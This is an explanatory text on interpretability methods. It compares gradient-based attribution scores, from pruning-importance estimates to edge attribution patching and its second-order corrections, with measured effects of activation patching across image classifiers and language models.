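Researchers have compared gradient scores with interventions in many networks that weren't built for these comparisons, from image classifiers to language models with 32 billion parameters. All the scores multiply the gradient by a weight, an activation or a change in activation. The results are therefore evidence about premise 3, that the first-order estimate approximates the effect of an intervention. Even the best results don't show that gradient magnitude alone would do as well.

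### Pruning image classifiers

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map showing where its pattern occurs. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to delete whole feature maps from trained networks. VGG-16 has 4,224 maps and so 2⁴²²⁴ possible subsets, too many to test, so they removed maps one at a time. The best way to choose each map would be to ablate every remaining one separately and delete the one that changes the loss least, a method they called the oracle.

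Because the oracle requires a lot of computation, they approximated it with the gradient multiplied by the activation. For each image, they averaged this product over the positions in the map and took the absolute value, then averaged the results over images.

One objection to the score, which also motivated Optimal Brain Damage, is that the first-order term averages out to zero once training has converged. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the term still varies from example to example. If it is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Near convergence, the score therefore measures how much the first-order term varies across examples and no longer estimates the change in the average loss, so the case for using it has to be empirical. In large networks adapted to recognise species of birds and flowers, it guided pruning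 better than the size of a filter's weights or activations did.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, measured importance as the squared change in loss and estimated it by squaring the gradient times the weight. For a filter, which has many weights, one can either add up the products and square the sum, or square each product and add up the squares. For two weights with products of 3 and −3, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 18. Only the first is a first-order estimate of removing the whole filter, because a linear approximation adds the two weights' effects, which cancel. Yet its correlation with measured importance was very low for large filters, which Molchanov and colleagues attributed to average gradients approaching zero at convergence.

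The 2019 scores reached a Spearman correlation above 0.93 with the oracle on modern networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ye found a correlation of only 0.27 on sorting, and several differences could explain the gap. The 2019 score includes the weight. It is also compared with changes in the loss, which varies smoothly, whereas Ye used exact-match accuracy. Each filter is one of thousands, so removing it is a small change, and a linear approximation is more accurate for a small change than for the removal of a twentieth of a network. Squaring the score also helps, because it then doesn't have to distinguish filters that lower the loss from filters that raise it.

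Removing some filters changes how much the others contribute, so the ranking goes out of date during pruning. Molchanov and colleagues therefore usually removed about 2% of the filters at a time, trained the network a little and scored the rest again. They cut 30% of the parameters of ResNet-101, a large image classifier, and lost 0.02% in accuracy.

A score that predicts the immediate damage from pruning may still be a poor predictor of the network's eventual accuracy. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the first-order scores of the removed parameters with the final test accuracy. Removing parameters with high scores should lower accuracy, so the correlation should be clearly negative. Kendall's coefficient was 0.046 (p = 0.39) for the first-order score and −0.006 for weight size. Neither value is distinguishable from zero, so the signs don't support the paper's interpretation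 of the first as evidence against the first-order score and the second as consistent with pruning by size. Both scores failed to predict the final accuracy, perhaps because training after pruning repairs much of the damage whichever parameters are removed.

### Edge attribution patching

In language models, researchers usually try to find the circuit responsible for a given task. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) does this by scoring edges, each of which carries the output of one component to one later component. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), computes attribution patching's first-order estimate for each edge, averages it over many prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the largest scores.

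Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit: identifying indirect objects, completing the documentation of Python functions, and continuing a range of years with a later year. EAP separated circuit edges from other edges better than ACDC, an automated method that patches edges one at a time, on two of the tasks, but did worse on the third.

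ACDC's recommended metric, the KL divergence from the original predictions, is useless for EAP. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unaltered model, so every edge has a gradient of exactly zero. Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference to avoid this.

They then checked the scores directly by patching the edges in the Python task, which was small enough to allow it. A straight-line fit between estimated and measured effects accounted for 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, which they took as a sign that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

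The slope is weak evidence that the estimates double the measured effects. In an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02, and the estimates are no more spread out than the measured effects. Swapping the two variables would give a slope of 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that activation patching doubles the effects. Particular outliers are better evidence of overestimation. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one such edge from its original value to its corrupted one, the metric followed a curve that flattened out, so a straight line with the curve's initial slope overshot it.

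#### Poor estimates, good circuits

A method with an R² of 0.27 can still recover a circuit well, because it only has to rank the circuit's edges above the others. Suppose a model has 100 edges. Ten of them form the circuit and have a true effect of 1, and the other 90 have no effect. A method estimates 6 for one circuit edge, 0.5 for each of the other nine, and 0 for the rest. Every nonzero estimate is off by a factor of two or six, and R² is 0.27, but the ten edges with the highest estimates are the ten in the circuit.

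The two tests also compare EAP with different references. R² uses activation patching, while the recovery test uses circuits that people found by hand, partly from other evidence. An edge that EAP misjudges relative to patching may still be in the published circuit. Syed and colleagues warn that those circuits are imperfect, so some of the errors and successes in the recovery test are noise.

They also tried the two methods in sequence, using EAP to discard most of the edges and ACDC to examine the rest. This did better than EAP alone, and they recommend it.

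### Errors across model families

Zhang and Wang made a much broader comparison for attention heads, using five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They compared attribution patching with activation patching on the indirect-object task, the greater-than task (which involves years) and simple factual completions. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. Their main error measure was the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects.

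Over fourteen combinations of model and task, this error ran from 7.4% to 68.7%. It was worst on factual completion, where no model had an error below 41%. For some of the combinations, they also ranked all the heads and computed Kendall's coefficient:

| Model and task | Heads | Error on top five heads | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 208 | 16.5% | 0.65 |
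| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 144 | 18.1% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 1,024 | 19.8% | 0.41 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 384 | 22.3% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 384 | 35.7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 144 | 44.1% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 208 | 51.7% | 0.72 |

A coefficient of 0.35 means that about 68% of the pairs of heads are in the right order, and 0.72 means 86%. The two best rankings are among the three rows with the largest errors. An estimate that is wrong by a similar factor for every head has a large error but keeps the heads in order. Small errors can change the order of heads whose true effects are nearly equal.

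Even the 0.72 can hide errors on individual prompts, because Zhang and Wang computed it from scores averaged over prompts. They also report that, for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, 47.3% of the true top five heads appeared in the estimated top five. Two lists of five can only overlap by a multiple of 20%, so this figure must be an average over individual prompts. On average, attribution patching missed more than half of a prompt's five most important heads, although its overall ranking was the best in the table.

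Attribution patching can miss an important head even on a task where its overall ranking is good. L4H11, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (both counted from zero), attends to the previous token and belongs to the published circuit for the indirect-object task. Its measured effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The estimated top 20 contained every head in the true top 20 except L4H11, so a researcher who patched only those 20 heads would never have tested it. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads like this, whose activations change a lot between the two prompts.

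### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the component, and argue that the component's own nonlinearity matters much less. For attention heads this is true almost by definition, because Zhang and Wang patched the head's output, after its softmax. Any nonlinearity in the response therefore comes from later in the network.

The claim is more informative for MLP neurons, because the patched value is the input to the neuron's activation function f. The second derivative of the whole metric was 2 to 66 times as large as f″, the second derivative of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with ½f″δ², where δ is the size of the change, produced errors of more than 750%.

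However, this comparison doesn't separate the two sources. Suppose the metric is M = 100f(z) with f(z) = z², so all the curvature is in the neuron's own function and the rest of the network is linear. A patch that moves z from 1 to 2 raises M from 100 to 400, but the linear approximation gives a rise of only 200, leaving 100 unaccounted for. The second derivative of M is 200, against 2 for f. The correction ½f″δ² supplies only 1 of the missing 100 because it omits the factor of 100 by which the later layers multiply the neuron's output.

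Another of their results suggests that the neuron's own activation function matters a good deal. The median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons in Pythia-410M before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched neurons after it. The two samples of neurons were different, but the later layers were the same, so a gap this large is hard to explain if those layers cause most of the error. The conclusion about downstream curvature is therefore safer for heads than for neurons.

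### A warning score and a correction

The second-order term can serve both as a warning and as a correction. With the notation used earlier, Zhang and Wang's reliability score is

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

which is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. If R is close to 0, the slope hardly changes over the move, at least at its initial rate of change. If R is near 1, the omitted term is as large as the estimate and could double it or cancel it. In the earlier example of an attention weight that rises from 0.01 to 0.80, the first-order estimate was 0.06 and the second-order term added 0.17, so R is about 2.9 and the estimate is plainly suspect. For L4H11, R was 1.32.

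Zhang and Wang suggest a cutoff of 0.3. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this cutoff flagged 40%, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, but false alarms matter much less than misses for a tool that decides where to use extra computation.

#### How the correction works

The matrix H would be enormous for a large component, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which two backward passes can compute. The first pass gives the gradient g. The dot product g·δ is a single number that depends on the activation, and the second pass differentiates it to give Hδ.

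If M = a₁a₂, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2, raising both activations by 1 changes M from 2 to 6. The gradient g is (a₂, a₁) = (2, 1) and the change in activations δ is (1, 1), so the first-order estimate g·δ is 3. The corrected estimate adds ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. With δ fixed, g·δ = a₂ + a₁, which has derivative 1 with respect to each activation, so Hδ = (1, 1) and δᵀHδ = 2. The corrected estimate is therefore 3 + 1 = 4, which equals the true change. On Pythia-410M, the corrected calculation took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

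For L4H11, the correction raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and the rank from 27th to 12th. The estimate was still only about half the true effect, but the corrected top 20 now matched the true one completely. Other results varied a lot (the figures are errors on the top five heads):

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller corrections | Integrated gradients, ten points |
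|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

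#### When one correction makes things worse

On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. A second-order estimate assumes that the slope keeps changing at its initial rate, which can be less accurate over a long move than assuming a constant slope.

The same thing happens when the attention weight falls from 0.80 to 0.01. The straight-line estimate is a drop of 0.95, not far from the true drop of 0.79. As the score falls, the slope steepens until the weight reaches 0.5, then flattens. The second-order term extends the initial steepening over the entire move, so the corrected estimate is a drop of 2.67, more than three times the true value.

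To reduce the error, Zhang and Wang divide the move into several steps and recompute the gradient and the correction at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate for the attention weight is a drop of 0.82. Doubling the number of steps divides the bound on the remaining error by four. In Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error from 47.5% to 18.0%, somewhat lower than the error with no correction.

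#### Errors that the corrections don't remove

The results in the bottom half of the table are harder to explain. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the exact patching effect as the number of points increases, so Zhang and Wang treat the method as the upper limit on accuracy. Yet with ten points, the error was still 63.9% on Pythia's factual completions. On the indirect-object task in the same model, the error was slightly larger with 35 points (18.5%) than with ten (17.3%).

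If curvature were the only problem, adding points should shrink the error towards zero. An error that levels off above zero suggests another cause, such as a mismatch between what the estimate changes and what the patch changes. In that case, part of the 69% at the top of the range does not come from the straight-line approximation, and it would be wrong to quote the figure as the error of attribution patching on factual recall. The results for GPT-2 and Qwen on indirect objects don't have this problem. The finer methods remove about four-fifths of the error there, which is good evidence that the error came from curvature.

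### EAP-IG, RelP and GIM

EAP-IG combines edge attribution patching with the form of integrated gradients that takes less compute. In this form, all the activations move together and each score is a share of their joint effect. Zhang and Wang tested EAP-IG with MIB, a benchmark that checks whether a proposed circuit behaves like the full model. One MIB score measures how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers as it grows, and another measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's.

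EAP-IG recovered more performance than EAP in all six combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the recovery score rose from 0.27 with EAP to 1.64 with EAP-IG. EAP-IG's departure from the full model was smaller than EAP's in the three combinations with smaller models and larger in the three with Gemma-2-2B. Zhang and Wang's method, with five smaller corrections, beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of the six combinations. A circuit test alters many edges at once, so it doesn't require accurate estimates of what each edge does alone.

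EAP-IG's results can also change with the prompts or the method's settings, according to a 2026 variance analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet that Zhang and Wang cite. A circuit from a single run could therefore include edges that a second run would leave out. Repeating the analysis on new prompts would reveal such differences, although scores that stay stable could still all be wrong in the same way.

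RelP (relevance patching) multiplies the change in activation by coefficients from a different set of backward rules instead of by the gradient. Zhang and Wang say it produces more faithful circuits, but they left it out of their error comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail.

GIM, the interaction-aware method mentioned earlier, changes the backward pass through softmax. The evidence on its accuracy is mixed, even within Zhang and Wang's paper. In a small comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. On the top five heads, it was significantly worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations. Its error for GPT-2 small on indirect objects was 54.7%, three times that of attribution patching.

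This may partly reflect the choice of reference. A method that credits two redundant tokens will look wrong when tokens are patched one at a time, though removing both might show that it is right. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that GIM aims to find faithful circuits, which is a separate goal from scoring single components accurately.

### Learning corrections from a few measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues present a method called Guided-AP. It starts from the first-order estimate, patches a small number of components exactly, and uses the errors it finds to adjust the estimates for the rest.

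Guided-AP relies on the fact that most components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, so adding one constant to all the estimates can improve many of them. It sorts the components into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, patches a few from each group, and takes the median error. It then adds that median to every estimate it hasn't checked, and uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

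The median matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 2, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.42. Adding 0.42 to the estimates for thousands of neurons with errors near 0.03 would make nearly all of those estimates worse.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with a method that spends the same computing time patching the components with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates unchanged. With 256 measurements per layer, Guided-AP's error was 17% to 26% lower for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B. In the Gemma tests, though, both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction improves the estimates for the many less important components but makes little difference to which ones rank highest.

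The sample has to be representative. As a control, Zhang and colleagues took the median error of the components with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest. This increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it in two of the three Gemma tasks.

Attribution patching also makes similar errors across prompts, so if it underestimates a head on some prompts of a task, it will often underestimate that head on others. Zhang and colleagues used past errors to correct each head's estimated average effect without any measurements on the new prompts. For factual completion, the correction removed 75% to 79% of the error in two Qwen models. For the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. They suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and a head's errors may differ on other prompts.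 Where the correction helped, they project that it would have to be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning it took.

### Gradients as a screen

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the survey by Zhang and colleagues, describes a two-step approach that most of this work supports. Researchers first use gradients to rank a large set of candidate components in a few passes, then intervene on the highest-ranked ones to test whether they are responsible for the prediction. The survey gives two reasons for the second step. Later computation can cancel an effect that the gradient detects, and the effect of a full intervention can differ from the gradient's linear estimate.

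How much work the screen saves depends heavily on the task. Each MLP layer in Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. In the Guided-AP experiments, Zhang and colleagues patched neurons in order of their estimated effects, kept the estimates for the rest, and counted how many patches it took to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect. Subject-verb agreement took 32 patches (0.2% of the layer), indirect objects took 2,416 (17%), and factual completion took 5,664 (40%). Finding only the top ten neurons takes far fewer patches.

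Checking gradient scores by patching can separate relevant edges from irrelevant ones that also score highly. This is still useful on a new task, even though Syed and colleagues found circuits better with the gradient method than with a method built on patching. False alarms were rare in their distribution of scores for indirect objects, with only six edges outside the published circuit having an estimated effect larger than 0.25 in either direction. But they could recognise those six only because the circuit was already known. On a new task, there is no known circuit to compare with, and the score alone doesn't show which high-scoring edges are relevant.

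The intervention also has to match the claim. Patching a single head supports a claim only about that head, for that pair of prompts and that metric. Showing that a set of heads is sufficient for the task requires altering everything outside the set together. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about Guided-AP, whose estimates can be accurate for each component in isolation without showing that the selected components form a working circuit.

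Checking only the top of the list misses components that the screen ranked too low, such as L4H11, and a researcher can't know in advance how far down to go. In GPT-2 small, it is sensible to patch all 144 heads. In a model with tens of thousands of candidates, the reliability score can add some suspicious components to the list, and Kramár and colleagues' check on random subsets can put an upper limit on how large a missed effect might be. Without a check of this kind, a gradient screen followed by patching is evidence that the tested components matter, but not that the others are unimportant.
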